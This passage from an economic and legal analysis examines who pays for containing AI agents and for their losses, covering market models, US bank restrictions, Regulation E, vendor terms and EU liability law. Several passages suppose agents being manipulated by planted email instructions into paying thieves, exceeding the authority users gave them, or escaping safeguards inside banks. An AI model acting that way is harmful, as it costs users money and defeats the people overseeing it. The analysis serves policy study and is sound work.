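Anderson's description only partly fits agents. Switching is a chore for someone who has connected ten accounts to an agent, which rewards vendors that arrive early. But serving another user is far from free, because each one needs computing and model time. An agent that sorts mail is also about as useful whether or not other people have one. And competition doesn't always lead vendors to skip containment, since the rivals Muse and dots both launched with it.

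### Buyers who cannot judge containment

Anderson used the economist George Akerlof's model of a used-car market to explain why bad security products drive out good ones. In the model, 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or "lemons", are worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who think they have an even chance of getting a good car offer $2,000. At that price, owners of good cars won't sell, so only lemons are left for sale and the price drops to $1,000.

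Suppose good containment costs an agent vendor $36 per user each year, and users would pay an extra $60 for it if they could verify it. They can't, but they believe that half of all agents have it, so they pay an extra $30 for any agent. A vendor that provides containment therefore recovers only $30 of its $36. If it drops containment, it saves the $36 and still collects the $30 until users realize. As more vendors do this, users lower their estimate of how many agents have containment, and the extra payment falls toward zero. Vendors and users then miss out on a trade worth $24 per user each year.

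An even chance may be a realistic starting belief, because many people in the coupon experiment described earlier assumed that a household device without a security label was about as safe as the rest of the market.

Vendors can try to show customers that their products are secure, but this may not lead them to spend enough on containment. In *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a model published by the Bank of Canada, clients can't see what a firm spends on security, though the firm may signal its spending to attract them. Firms in the model still invest too little unless a regulator sets a minimum or makes them bear more of their clients' losses. Anthropic's public account of how it contains Claude could work as a signal because security specialists can test parts of it. Most households can't, so they would have to rely on what those specialists report.

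An outside evaluation could also help, but Anderson warned that the result depends on who pays for it. Under the Orange Book, an American scheme, the government itself evaluated the products it was going to rely on. Under a later European scheme and its successor, the Common Criteria, vendors chose and paid the evaluators, so they could shop around for the one that asked the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputes over Common Criteria evaluations and found the approach unsatisfactory in every one. A safety certificate for agents would have the same weakness if vendors picked the certifier.

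### Leaving the work to somebody else

Several parties can help keep an agent safe, which tempts each of them to rely on the others. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* analyzes three ways a system's safety can depend on people's efforts. In his model, each party gains some value if the system works and has a cost for each unit of effort. The ratio of value to cost determines who does the work.

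| Safety depends on | Who sets the level of safety | Possible example with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's total effort | The party with the highest ratio, while the rest do nothing | The model provider, the agent vendor and the mail service all filter planted instructions |
| The smallest effort | The party with the lowest ratio | A group email leaks if any one recipient's agent leaks it |
| The largest effort | The party with the highest ratio, while the rest do nothing | Every vendor can use the best free sandbox |

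Suppose ten vendors use the same free filter against planted instructions, and a $1 million improvement would save each of them $300,000. No vendor would pay for it alone, although together they would save $3 million. If one were large enough to save $1.2 million, it would pay, and the other nine would benefit for free. Varian found that when the parties are identical and protection depends on their total effort, adding more parties doesn't increase that total, even though the ideal amount rises.

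A careful user may give up on precautions when safety depends on whoever makes the least effort. If ten people receive a group email and each has an agent with a 2% yearly chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one agent does is about 18%. A recipient who eliminates their own risk lowers this only to about 17%.

The order of decisions also affects safety. Varian showed that when safety depends on the parties' combined effort, the one who acts first may do nothing and leave the work to the next, and safety is then no better than if both had decided at once. OpenClaw resembles this case because the project ships the program with isolation off and leaves users to add it.

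### Two models of AI markets

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that provides an AI model to several competing firms, for example travel agencies whose customer-service chatbot might give unqualified legal advice. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each firm then negotiates its fee with the provider, chooses how much to spend on further training, and competes for customers. Accidents cost the firms money through penalties or lost reputation. Training makes accidents rarer with diminishing returns, following a formula mathematically identical to one of Gordon and Loeb's.

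In the basic version of Tsoy's analysis, accidents don't cost the provider anything directly, but it can charge higher fees for a safer model. It may still spend too little on safety because the firms that use the model keep part of the benefit. Suppose the provider and the firms have equal bargaining power, the firms pay by subscription and do some safety training themselves, and quadrupling the provider's safety data only doubles the data's value to the firms. Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider collects a quarter of the data that would maximize everyone's combined profit. The firms would all gain by paying the provider to collect more, but they don't because each negotiates separately.

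Making the provider liable doesn't necessarily increase safety spending. Suppose an accident costs a firm $1 million and a new law moves $400,000 of that to the provider. In Tsoy's model, the provider recovers the expected cost through higher access fees, and safety spending and profits don't change. If the law instead adds liability beyond what the firms already pay, total safety spending rises when training can prevent most of the accidents. When it can't, the added cost mainly reduces profits, which weakens the incentive to invest in safety.

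The provider can pass on its liability so neatly because it negotiates with the firms over safety spending as well as fees. A household doesn't negotiate with Meta or OpenAI, so moving losses from users to a vendor could change the vendor's behavior more than moving them between two companies would. Tsoy also assumes that safety spending never makes the AI less useful, but much containment does.

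Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the incentive problem to grow as agents improve. The cost of having an agent do a task keeps falling, but checking the result still takes human time. Suppose a task costs $10 to automate and takes half an hour of human time, also worth $10, to check. If the cost of automation falls to $1, checking rises from 50% to 91% of the total cost, so anyone trying to save money will look for savings in checking first.

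Catalini and colleagues argue that it becomes "privately rational" for firms to deploy agents without verifying their work, because the firm keeps the gains while hidden errors build up and harm other people. They call this a "Trojan Horse" externality because the output scores well on the firm's measures but doesn't do what people wanted. They also warn against using AI to check AI, since both may miss the same mistakes.

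Containment avoids part of this problem. If an agent's card works only at the electric company, the possible loss is limited even when nobody checks the payments, and the limit still applies when the model makes errors it can't recognize. But containment can't reveal that the agent filed a tax letter under advertising. Catalini and colleagues also see a pressure in the opposite direction, because firms that can verify and guarantee their agents' work will have an advantage once the work is cheap. Neither their model nor Tsoy's measures what vendors spend.

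### Why vendors may contain agents anyway

Containment can save users enough time to cover its cost, even before it prevents any loss. Anthropic's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, which on the earlier assumptions would save a household about $204 worth of time a year. In the $12 example, the user needs only another $4 of benefit to break even, or 12 minutes saved at $20 an hour. An agent that can work unattended overnight is also easier to sell than one that stops to ask permission. But containment doesn't give a vendor this advantage over a rival whose agent has neither prompts nor containment, since that agent is just as convenient until something goes wrong.

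Reputation gives large vendors another reason to spend on containment. Suppose a vendor has 10 million subscribers who each pay $240 a year, and a widely reported incident would drive away 1% of them for a year. The vendor would lose $24 million in sales. If better containment cut the yearly chance of such an incident from 20% to 5%, it would be worth $3.6 million a year, or 36 cents per user. That could pay for some engineering, but not for a separate container for each user at the $19 a year estimated earlier. A start-up with few customers has less to lose. Concern for reputation also motivates vendors only if people can trace the harm to the agent, which is difficult when a thief uses a stolen password months later.

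Business customers can demand better containment than households can, because they may have security staff who can examine it and contracts large enough to influence a vendor. Households that use the same product get the same protection. Anderson's paper gives two reasons why business demand may not protect households. Managers often buy products they know to be inferior from big-name suppliers, because they are less likely to be fired for that choice. Software companies also like to disable features in cheaper versions. Anderson quotes the French economist Jules Dupuit, who wrote in 1849 that railways left third-class carriages without roofs to keep people who could afford second class from traveling third. A vendor could likewise reserve its strictest containment for business plans, even if giving it to everyone would cost little.

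Free, shared tools reduce the cost of containment for everyone. Any vendor can use bubblewrap and gVisor, the open-source programs that Anthropic relies on. Free riding is useful here, since one party's effort can protect many others. If such tools brought the price of the $12 safeguard below $8, the user would buy it without outside pressure. But the tools' developers may do too little to improve them, because they have no direct reason to consider the benefits to everyone else.

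### When a vendor might spend too much

Competition can push safety spending too high as well as too low. In Tsoy's model, a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals. Because this doesn't benefit the industry as a whole, competing firms spend more than would maximize their combined profit. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to five firms, assuming that the provider does little safety training and that doubling the safety data halves the preventable cost of accidents. Similarity runs from 0 (unrelated products) to 1 (interchangeable products).

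| Similarity of the firms' products | Safety data compared with the best level for industry profit | Compared with the best level for profit and consumers' benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53% more | 3% less |
| 0.8 | 91% more | 9% more |

The last column includes what consumers gain from the products but not the direct harm that accidents do to them. Tsoy adds that harm in an appendix. If training can prevent the accidents, the overspending in the bottom row disappears once an accident costs consumers more than about 22 cents for every dollar it costs the firm. Consumers' losses could easily exceed that level if a vendor refunds few of them.

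Vendors can also waste money on the wrong protection. Because buyers can't judge containment, a vendor may prefer features that look safe to ones that work. A full virtual machine may be excessive for an agent that only compares electricity prices and can't access the user's accounts. Anderson noted that American banks spent less on cash-machine security than European banks did but had much less fraud, because they spent it more effectively.

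A vendor that has to refund losses may take up too much of its users' time to avoid paying refunds. Asking for approval of every change costs the vendor almost nothing, but on the earlier assumptions it takes up $243 worth of a household's time each year.

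## Who bears the loss when an agent misuses a bank account?

In the United States, who bears the loss depends mostly on whether the customer legally authorized the payment. If so, the customer bears it; otherwise, the bank usually has to refund most of it. In the fall of 2026, several large banks blocked outside agents and then specified in their terms who bears the loss.

### Six weeks of new restrictions

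*씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) dates the first restriction to 13 October, when CNBC reported that JPMorgan Chase was keeping agents such as Meta's Muse from accessing accounts directly. JPMorgan warned on its results call of "rogue agents" that could number in the thousands, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). The bank is building its own tools to protect customers and won't admit outside agents until the tools are ready.

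Bank of America told CNBC on 14 October that it was limiting agents' access to deposits while it worked out who is liable for payments that an AI authorizes. It also wanted a person to approve any money leaving an account. Citi said that outside agents may not log in to customers' accounts or make transactions on its digital platforms, though customers can still let certain data-sharing services read their account information. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that by 19 October, four of the biggest US banks were turning away agents that tried to use a customer's login.

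These blocks are a form of containment that the bank imposes, rather than the vendor or the user. A mail agent with read-only access could check whether last month's electricity payment went through but couldn't make the next one.

Some agents got past the blocks. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported on 23 October that major banks were detecting unapproved agents inside accounts. In many cases, customers had given an agent their username and password, against the bank's terms. An agent that logs in with the right password from the customer's own computer can look much like the customer.

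In November, several banks addressed customers' use of AI agents. 송 reports that PNC changed its terms on 18 November and that Citizens emailed customers the same week to warn them that they were responsible for everything an AI assistant did. Citi added a section on outside agents to its online agreement that month. Wells Fargo's new terms, which took effect on 24 November, treat every transaction by a customer's agent, human or AI, as authorized, even if the customer didn't want or intend it.

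### What Citi's customers agree to

Citi's agreement (2026) cautions customers against using any third-party agent. If they give one their password anyway, Citi will treat "any access and actions taken by the agent as authorized by You." It will also treat as authorized any access and actions by someone who later obtains the password from the agent, including through a leak. Customers must monitor the agent, and Citi accepts no duty to check whether an action matched their instructions.

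Suppose a thief steals a customer's password from the agent's vendor and transfers $2,000. Under the agreement, Citi treats the transfer as if the customer had made it, even though the customer had no way to inspect the vendor's security.

An earlier version, Citi's *TERMS & CONDITIONS*, already let the bank treat any login with valid codes as authorized, "regardless of the identity of the individual." But federal law protected customers whose passwords were stolen, so that clause can't have settled every dispute. The new section also makes customers responsible for an agent's misunderstandings, requires them to monitor it, and adds an explicit rule for leaks.

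The agreement makes customers responsible for an agent's mistakes, and for actions beyond the authority they gave it, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law." The sentence about leaked passwords has no such exception, but federal law applies whether or not a contract mentions it.

The new section doesn't apply to AI agents and tools that Citi provides through its own website or app. The same mistake could therefore fall under different rules depending on who supplied the agent. However, the exemption doesn't guarantee a refund.

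### Security or deposits

The banks have practical reasons for caution. A shared password typically lets an agent do anything the customer can do online, even if the customer wanted it to pay only one bill, and the bank hasn't vetted the agent's software. Bank of America says it is working with agent providers to avoid cases where customers can't trace money an agent has moved.

Also, a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorized, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) explains. If an agent spends $400 and the customer says the limit was $100, the bank has no record of the instruction, and a customer who merely regrets the purchase could say the same thing.

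Critics suspect that banks are also protecting cheap deposits. US checking accounts pay an average of 0.1% interest, and Albu cites a warning from the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, that agents could automatically move household cash into accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. If an agent moved a household's $10,000 out of checking, the household would earn $330 to $500 a year instead of $10, and the extra interest could cover the cost of a separate computer for the agent.

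Citi's exemption for its own agents could reflect a desire to keep deposits or a policy of trusting only software it has tested. *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026) reports that some of the banks blocking agents are helping Meta design an official way for agents to access accounts, which suggests that these banks object at least partly to shared passwords. Whether the official route lets an agent move savings to a rival bank will reveal more about their motives.

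The other main criticism is that the terms put losses on people who can do little to prevent them. Customers can refuse to share a password, but once they share it, they can't secure the vendor's servers. The bank can't either, though it can notice and hold an unusual transfer. The vendor has the most control over its own security, but the bank's agreement with the customer doesn't bind the vendor.

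### How Regulation E divides a loss

*Regulation E* is the set of federal rules that implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. It covers most electronic payments from a consumer's bank account, including debit card purchases and online bill payments, but generally not wire transfers.

A transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the customer initiated it without actual authority and the customer got no benefit from it. But if the customer gave someone the card or password, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorized until the customer tells the bank that the person may no longer make them.

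The regulation's official interpretation applies this exclusion even when the person does more than the customer allowed. If a customer gives a relative the password to pay one $200 bill, and the relative takes $2,000, the customer is liable for all of it. 송 notes that the examples are people, such as family members and coworkers, and don't mention AI agents. Because notice to the bank ends the exclusion, customers have good reason to follow the advice in *Banks warn customers* (Mark, 2026) to keep written proof that they revoked an agent's access.

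When a transfer is unauthorized, the customer's share of the loss depends on how quickly they report it. Suppose a customer learns on Monday that a thief has stolen their bank password. The thief takes $300 on Tuesday and another $2,000 on Friday, unless the bank has blocked the password by then.

| When the customer tells the bank | Limit on the customer's share | Customer loses | Bank loses |
|---|---|---|---|
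| Wednesday, within two business days | $50 | $50 | $250 |
| The following Monday | $500 | $500 | $1,800 |
| More than 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing the theft | None for transfers after the 60th day | $500, plus any transfers after the 60th day | $1,800 |

The larger amounts apply only if the bank can show that an earlier report would have prevented the later transfers. Carelessness, such as writing a PIN on a debit card, doesn't increase the customer's share of the loss. In a dispute, the bank has to prove that the customer authorized the transfer. It normally gets 10 business days to investigate, or up to 45 days if it credits the disputed money to the account in the meantime.

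### The same loss in three cases

Suppose a customer has given an agent their bank password, $2,000 goes to the wrong person, and the customer reports it the next day.

If an agent misreads an invoice and pays a stranger, the customer probably bears the whole loss, however a court classifies the agent. Under Regulation E, a "person" is a human being or an organization. If software is neither, the agent is only the customer's tool, and the customer made the transfer. If the vendor counts as the person behind the agent, the customer is liable when the vendor exceeds its authority, because the customer gave it the password. The customer can still make a claim against the vendor or ask the stranger to return the money.

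Suppose a thief manipulates the agent by planting an instruction in an email, and the agent sends the thief $2,000. The bank can argue that the agent still made the transfer, using a password the customer had given it, just as a bookkeeper tricked into paying a false invoice would still have made the payment. The customer can reply that the thief initiated the transfer and never had any authority to do so.

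The official interpretation treats a transfer as unauthorized when a thief obtains the password from the customer by fraud, but here the thief never had the password. The existing text therefore seems to favor the bank, although a court might decide that a planted instruction is closer to taking over a computer by remote control than to deceiving a bookkeeper. The customer would have a much better claim for a loss of the same size if the same email had made the agent reveal the password and the thief had then logged in.

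**Hackers breach the agent's vendor.** They steal the password and make the transfer. On an ordinary reading, this transfer is unauthorized, because the customer gave the password to the vendor, not the hackers. The customer would lose $50 and the bank $1,950, but under Citi's terms the customer would lose all $2,000. Beliūnas describes a shared password as a transfer of liability under Regulation E. That description fits well when the agent itself misuses the password, but it is much less certain when a stranger steals it.

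Some attacks fall between the last two cases. An intruder who takes over an exposed OpenClaw control page could order a payment without learning the bank password. The customer would not have given the intruder access, but the customer's agent would still have carried out the payment.

No court or regulator appears to have tested any of this on an AI agent, as 송 reports. The first case is the clearest because both readings lead to the same result. The other two are open, and the banks' terms and the regulation seem to differ most in the third.

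### Can a contract reduce these rights?

A customer cannot sign away the rights granted by the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. A bank's agreement may make the customer liable for less than Regulation E allows, but not for more.

The banks' best reply is that their terms don't waive any rights, because a transfer is unauthorized only if whoever made it lacked actual authority, and a customer who accepts the terms and then shares a password has arguably granted that authority. But if a bank can define a hacker's transfer as authorized, it could do the same for every stolen card, and the $50 limit on liability would protect nobody. A bank has a stronger case for the agent's own actions, because there its terms mostly repeat the existing exclusion.

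A term can affect customers even if no court would enforce it. Someone who believes the bank owes them nothing may not bother to report a theft. In the example above, waiting from Wednesday until the following Monday raises the customer's loss from $50 to $500.

It is also unclear whether Regulation E could make an agent's vendor pay. The regulation covers a company that doesn't hold the customer's account if the company issues a card or other means of access to the account and has no agreement with the bank about that access. A vendor that only stores the customer's bank password has probably not issued a means of access. If so, customers would have to rely on the vendor's terms and on general law, including product liability.

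*AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that federal banking agencies had spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite. Regulators privately welcomed the banks' October restrictions, according to Albu, but officials thought the law might need to clarify how customers authorize agents and who is liable when something goes wrong.

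PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on 7 December that regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies assign responsibility unfairly. This is consistent with the welcome in October, because a regulator can approve of keeping agents out of accounts and still object to charging customers for a theft after one gets in. Courts may rule first, since lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

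### Paying by card

A customer is usually better protected when the agent pays by credit card. The Truth in Lending Act, a separate federal law, limits the customer's liability for unauthorized credit card charges to $50, no matter how late the customer reports them. Visa and Mastercard usually reduce that to zero under their own policies, which also cover most debit card purchases.

These limits don't help much when an agent buys the wrong thing, because the customer gave it permission to use the card. But credit card customers can dispute a charge when a shop fails to deliver what it agreed to, no matter who placed the order. A customer can dispute the payment for a television that never arrives, but has to rely on the shop's return policy if the agent orders the wrong size and the shop delivers it.

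In April 2025, Mastercard announced Agent Pay and Visa announced Intelligent Commerce. Both let agents make purchases with a substitute number instead of the real card number, and the customer can limit how the substitute is used. A thief who steals the substitute can do less with it than with the real one, and the customer can cancel it without replacing the card. The restricted mail agent described earlier relies on the same idea.

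The schemes can also supply some of the evidence that banks lack. The card network can identify an agent's purchase and check it against the customer's limits. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, adds a digitally signed record of what the customer allowed the agent to buy. Such a record would settle the dispute over whether the limit was $100 or $400, but it wouldn't help if a planted instruction made the agent buy a $150 gift card under a $200 limit, because the record would show a permitted purchase.

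### Rules in the UK and the EU

In the UK and the EU, banks generally have to refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. The customer bears at most £35 in the UK or €50 in the EU, but can bear the whole loss if they fail to protect a password intentionally or through gross negligence. If a court regards handing a password to an agent as gross negligence, doing so is riskier there than under Regulation E, where a customer's carelessness doesn't affect liability.

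European customers also have a safer option. Licensed payment companies can start a payment from a customer's account through a connection that the bank must provide. If the customer didn't authorize the payment, the bank refunds the customer first and recovers the money from the payment company if that company was at fault. An agent's vendor could get a license itself or work through a company that has one. UK banks must also refund many customers whom criminals trick into sending money, but it is unclear whether this covers payments by a tricked agent.

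### How each rule affects containment

Suppose containing an agent costs $36 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $2,000 theft from 3% to 1%. That prevents an average of $40 in losses a year, so containment is worth slightly more than it costs. The table shows who would save the $40 under each rule.

| Rule | User saves | Bank saves | Vendor saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer bears the whole loss, as in Citi's terms | $40 | $0 | $0 |
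| Regulation E, with a report within two business days | $1 | $39 | $0 |
| Regulation E, with a later report and a $500 share | $10 | $30 | $0 |
| EU law, when a licensed vendor is at fault | About $1 | $0 | About $39 |

The banks' terms give users a reason to spend the $36, but only if they have read the terms and know the risk. The terms also weaken a bank's reason to reduce the risk. Suppose a bank could halve the 3% risk by holding unusual transfers for a day, at a cost of $5 per customer. This would prevent an average of $30 in losses per customer, but the bank would not have had to pay any of that $30.

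Regulation E has the opposite effect, because a user who expects a refund saves only $1 by containing the agent, though fear of losing mail or private messages may still be reason enough to contain it. The bank has $39 at stake but can't install a sandbox on the customer's laptop. It can restrict what the agent does with the account by limiting payment amounts, holding payments to new recipients or allowing only read access.

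A bank that has to pay refunds may also restrict agents too much. Blocking all transfers prevents the $2,000 theft, but it also prevents the agent from paying the electricity bill or moving savings to a better account. The bank loses nothing when the customer has to do these jobs by hand, and it may gain if the customer never moves the savings.

Some U.S. banks are also tightening controls on the AI agents they run themselves, to keep them from acting outside their safeguards (Reuters, *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards*, 2026). If one of these agents causes a loss, the bank cannot blame a customer for letting it in. This fits the idea that banks take more care when they expect to bear the loss, although they would have other reasons to worry about an agent out of control in their systems.

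In all three US rows, the agent's vendor saves no money when a loss is prevented, because Regulation E and the banks' terms divide losses only between the bank and the customer. An official access agreement, like those banks are discussing with Meta, could change that. Under one, a bank could require the vendor to cover thefts its agent causes, or admit only agents that meet a minimum standard of containment.

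## What does the law make the makers of agents pay for?

An agent's vendor rarely has to pay when the agent loses a user's money. Payment law mostly doesn't cover the vendor, so a claim against it has to be based on its contract with the user or on general rules about defective products and carelessness. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains that US courts cannot impose damages on software, so they have to hold a user, a developer or some other legal person responsible for what an agent does.

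### What vendors accept in their terms

The section on dots in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, makes users responsible for what a dot does, shares and buys on their behalf. Users must also set appropriate limits, review the dot's actions, monitor their accounts and promptly report payment errors to their bank. If a Citi customer reports an error, the bank may treat the payment as authorized, in which case neither company accepts the loss.

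Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make US users responsible for all of Claude's actions. Anthropic warns that these actions may contain errors and that users shouldn't rely on them without checking them independently. Google's *Terms of Service* (2026) hold users responsible for what they do with their accounts. Google's terms for *Gemini Enterprise*, a business product, go further and make the customer "solely responsible" for supervising agents and for everything the agents do.

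OpenClaw's developers give the program away under the MIT License, according to its *Credits* page. *The MIT License, Line by Line* (2016) reproduces the license, which provides software "as is" and rules out any liability for the software's authors.

The table compares the most each company would owe under its US terms, assuming a subscriber has paid $20 a month for at least a year.

| Developer | Limit for a subscriber | Limit for a free user | Must a private user cover the developer's costs if an outsider sues it? |
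|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $240 | $100 | No |
| Anthropic | $120 | $100 | Yes |
| Google | $240 | $200 | No |
| OpenClaw | $0 | $0 | No |

These amounts are caps, and a user still has to prove that the company broke the contract or some other legal duty. Anthropic also excludes direct losses as far as the law allows, so its cap matters mainly if a court rejects that exclusion. Subscribers get a higher cap, but Loyal Agents, a project that compared four companies' consumer terms, found that paying for a better plan didn't materially change who bears the risk.

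Liability caps give vendors little reason to spend money on containment. In the earlier bank example, $36 of containment cut the yearly chance of a $2,000 theft from 3% to 1%, preventing an average of $40 in losses. With a $240 cap, that containment saves the vendor at most $4.80 if every victim makes a successful claim, and 24 cents if one in 20 does. Few people will pursue $240, especially since OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require private arbitration for most disputes and prohibit class actions. New users have 30 days to opt out of arbitration, and anyone can still use a small claims court.

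A liability cap also gives the vendor little financial reason to limit how much an agent can lose. With a $240 cap, the vendor owes the same amount whether the agent loses $300 or $5,000, so it gains nothing from a spending limit that prevents the larger loss.

Anthropic's terms can make the user pay for a claim against Anthropic. Suppose an agent leaks a user's emails and one of the user's friends sues Anthropic, which pays $10,000 in damages and $15,000 in legal fees. Under the terms, the user has agreed to reimburse all $25,000, although a court might refuse to enforce that against a household.

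### Consumer laws that override the terms

European users have a better contract with OpenAI, whose *Europe Terms of Use* apply the cap only to business use. The company promises consumers reasonable skill and care, and it accepts responsibility for losses that result from its breach of the terms or that were reasonably foreseeable. But the section on dots still applies, so OpenAI could argue that the user was responsible for a bad payment.

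An older European version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* caps the company's liability at the greater of six months' fees or €100. The cap doesn't apply to fraud, to death or injury caused by negligence, or to anything else for which the law forbids a limit. That last exception could matter a lot, because unfair terms don't bind consumers in the EU, and a term that inappropriately restricts claims for poor performance may be unfair. EU law also requires digital services to match their description and work as consumers can reasonably expect, even if people provide personal data instead of paying money. If a service falls short, the consumer can demand a fix, a lower price or a way out of the contract. National law governs damages.

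Few users will know which clauses a court would ignore. Birhane (2026) examines the terms of six AI services from an EU consumer's point of view, notes that people generally don't understand such terms, and raises new concerns about responsibility and liability.

In the United States, protection varies by state. California law, which governs the OpenAI and Google terms, generally doesn't let a company escape liability for fraud, deliberate harm or gross negligence. A vendor therefore has a reason to avoid extreme carelessness, such as ignoring a serious security flaw it knows about. For ordinary mistakes, though, the liability caps may well hold.

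The caps don't bind people who never accepted the terms. A user's friend whose letters leak can sue a vendor for more than $240, but needs a legal ground for the claim.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU has had rules on defective products since 1985, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. They let victims claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) updates these rules for products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by the same date.

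The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the user's computer or in the cloud. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable without fault. The company can be liable even if another company supplied the model. The start date is harder to apply to an online agent, such as Muse, that launched earlier but keeps changing. A large enough update can count as a new product, and courts may have to decide which updates qualify.

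A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other factors, how people will foreseeably use it and whether it meets cybersecurity requirements. An agent that reads email will predictably encounter planted instructions, so a vendor could hardly argue that an ordinary prompt injection was unforeseeable.

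A maker can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after it released the product. This defense fails if the maker still controls the software and the defect comes from an update or the lack of a necessary security update. The maker can owe the victim less if the user neglected to install an available fix, but not because an attacker exploited the flaw.

Courts can also help victims get evidence by ordering a vendor to disclose relevant records, and can presume that the product was defective if the vendor refuses. This could matter a great deal with cloud agents, because the vendor may have the only full log of what the agent read and did.

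Contracts cannot limit this liability, so the caps above don't apply to it. The directive also removes an old €500 minimum for claims and the overall ceiling on liability, according to the *EU Product Liability Directive 101 Chart*.

Free open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. OpenClaw probably qualifies, since it costs nothing and a nonprofit foundation now looks after it. Its founder works for OpenAI, which has promised to keep the project independent. A company's support for a free program doesn't by itself make supplying the program a business, though someone could argue that OpenClaw has become commercial. If another company builds OpenClaw into a paid product, it is liable for defects in the free code as well as in its own. A person who installs OpenClaw directly may have nobody to claim compensation from.

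### Why stolen money usually doesn't count

The directive compensates people for only three kinds of damage, which the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* lists as death or injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for work. Money that an agent sends to a thief fits none of them. The directive's introduction states that *pure economic loss*, a financial loss that doesn't result from injury or damage to property or data, isn't enough to create liability. ActuIA also concludes that lost money isn't covered.

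| What a defective agent does | Likely result under the directive |
|---|---|
| Sends €2,000 to a thief | No compensation |
| Deletes family photos | The cost of restoring them, or nothing if a free backup exists |
| Wipes a file used both privately and for work | No compensation |
| Leaks private letters | No compensation, though data protection law may help |
| Turns off the heating and makes someone ill | Compensation for the illness |

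The directive therefore rewards some kinds of containment much more than others. Suppose an incident costs a household €2,000 in stolen money and €400 to recover deleted photos, and containment cuts the yearly chance of it from 3% to 1%. The household's expected loss falls by €48 a year, but the vendor's falls by €8, because the vendor is liable only for recovering the photos. A vendor would gain from a folder setting that prevents deletion, like the one in Claude Cowork, but not from a spending limit.

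The EU's data protection law can fill part of the gap for leaks. People can claim compensation, including for distress, when a company's unlawful handling of their data harms them. After a breach, the company has to prove that its security was appropriate. The user's contacts can claim too, which gives vendors some reason to protect people who never chose the agent.

Another proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault in lawsuits over AI, potentially including lawsuits over lost money where national law allows them. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left and the case for trying again. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Parliament's centrist parties disagree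 about whether to do so. A Green member argued that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative. The existing directive already covers a house fire caused by a charger, but it would not cover the loss if an agent emptied someone's bank account.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation from 2024, sets security requirements that companies must meet before anyone suffers a loss. It covers devices and software sold in the EU, along with the cloud services they need to work. A desktop agent such as Cowork would normally be covered, but one used only through a website may not be.

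Some duties have applied since 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it, and provide more details within 72 hours. They must also report severe security incidents. Better containment can mean fewer incidents to report. However, the deadlines start only when the company learns of the problem, which could discourage some vendors from looking hard.

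The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Products will need a secure default configuration and security updates, with automatic installation on by default where appropriate. Manufacturers generally have to provide these updates for at least five years, free of charge. They must also limit the ways attackers can get into a product and the damage an incident can do.

This last duty comes close to requiring containment, but the Act doesn't mention sandboxes for agents. Whether a product counts as secure depends on its risks. Anthropic might argue that Claude Code's automatic checker is enough for programmers, even with the sandbox off. That argument would be harder to make for a household agent with access to a mailbox and a payment card.

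Companies that break the Act's main requirements face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of their worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in revenue and 10 million users, the maximum would be €250 million, or €25 per user. The fine doesn't depend on what kind of loss users suffer, so the Act can give a vendor a reason to prevent thefts that the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover. The Act doesn't reward vendors for doing more than it requires. Breaking its rules can also make a vendor more likely to lose a product liability case, because a court can presume that a product is defective if it violates safety requirements meant to prevent the harm that occurred.

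Organizations that support open-source projects, which may include the OpenClaw Foundation, have lighter duties and don't face these fines. The Act may therefore do the least for users whose agent has isolation turned off by default.

### Carelessness and defective software in the United States

US law has no equivalent of the new EU directive, so victims mostly rely on older rules about negligence and defective products. A common test of negligence, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, compares the cost of a precaution with the average loss it would prevent. Under this test, a company could be negligent if it omits containment that costs $36 and prevents $40 in losses, though courts rarely have such exact figures. The test also counts losses to people other than the user, so a vendor could be negligent for leaving out a safeguard that its own customers wouldn't buy. The $12 safeguard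 in the earlier example would save the user only $8, but it would save everyone together $20.

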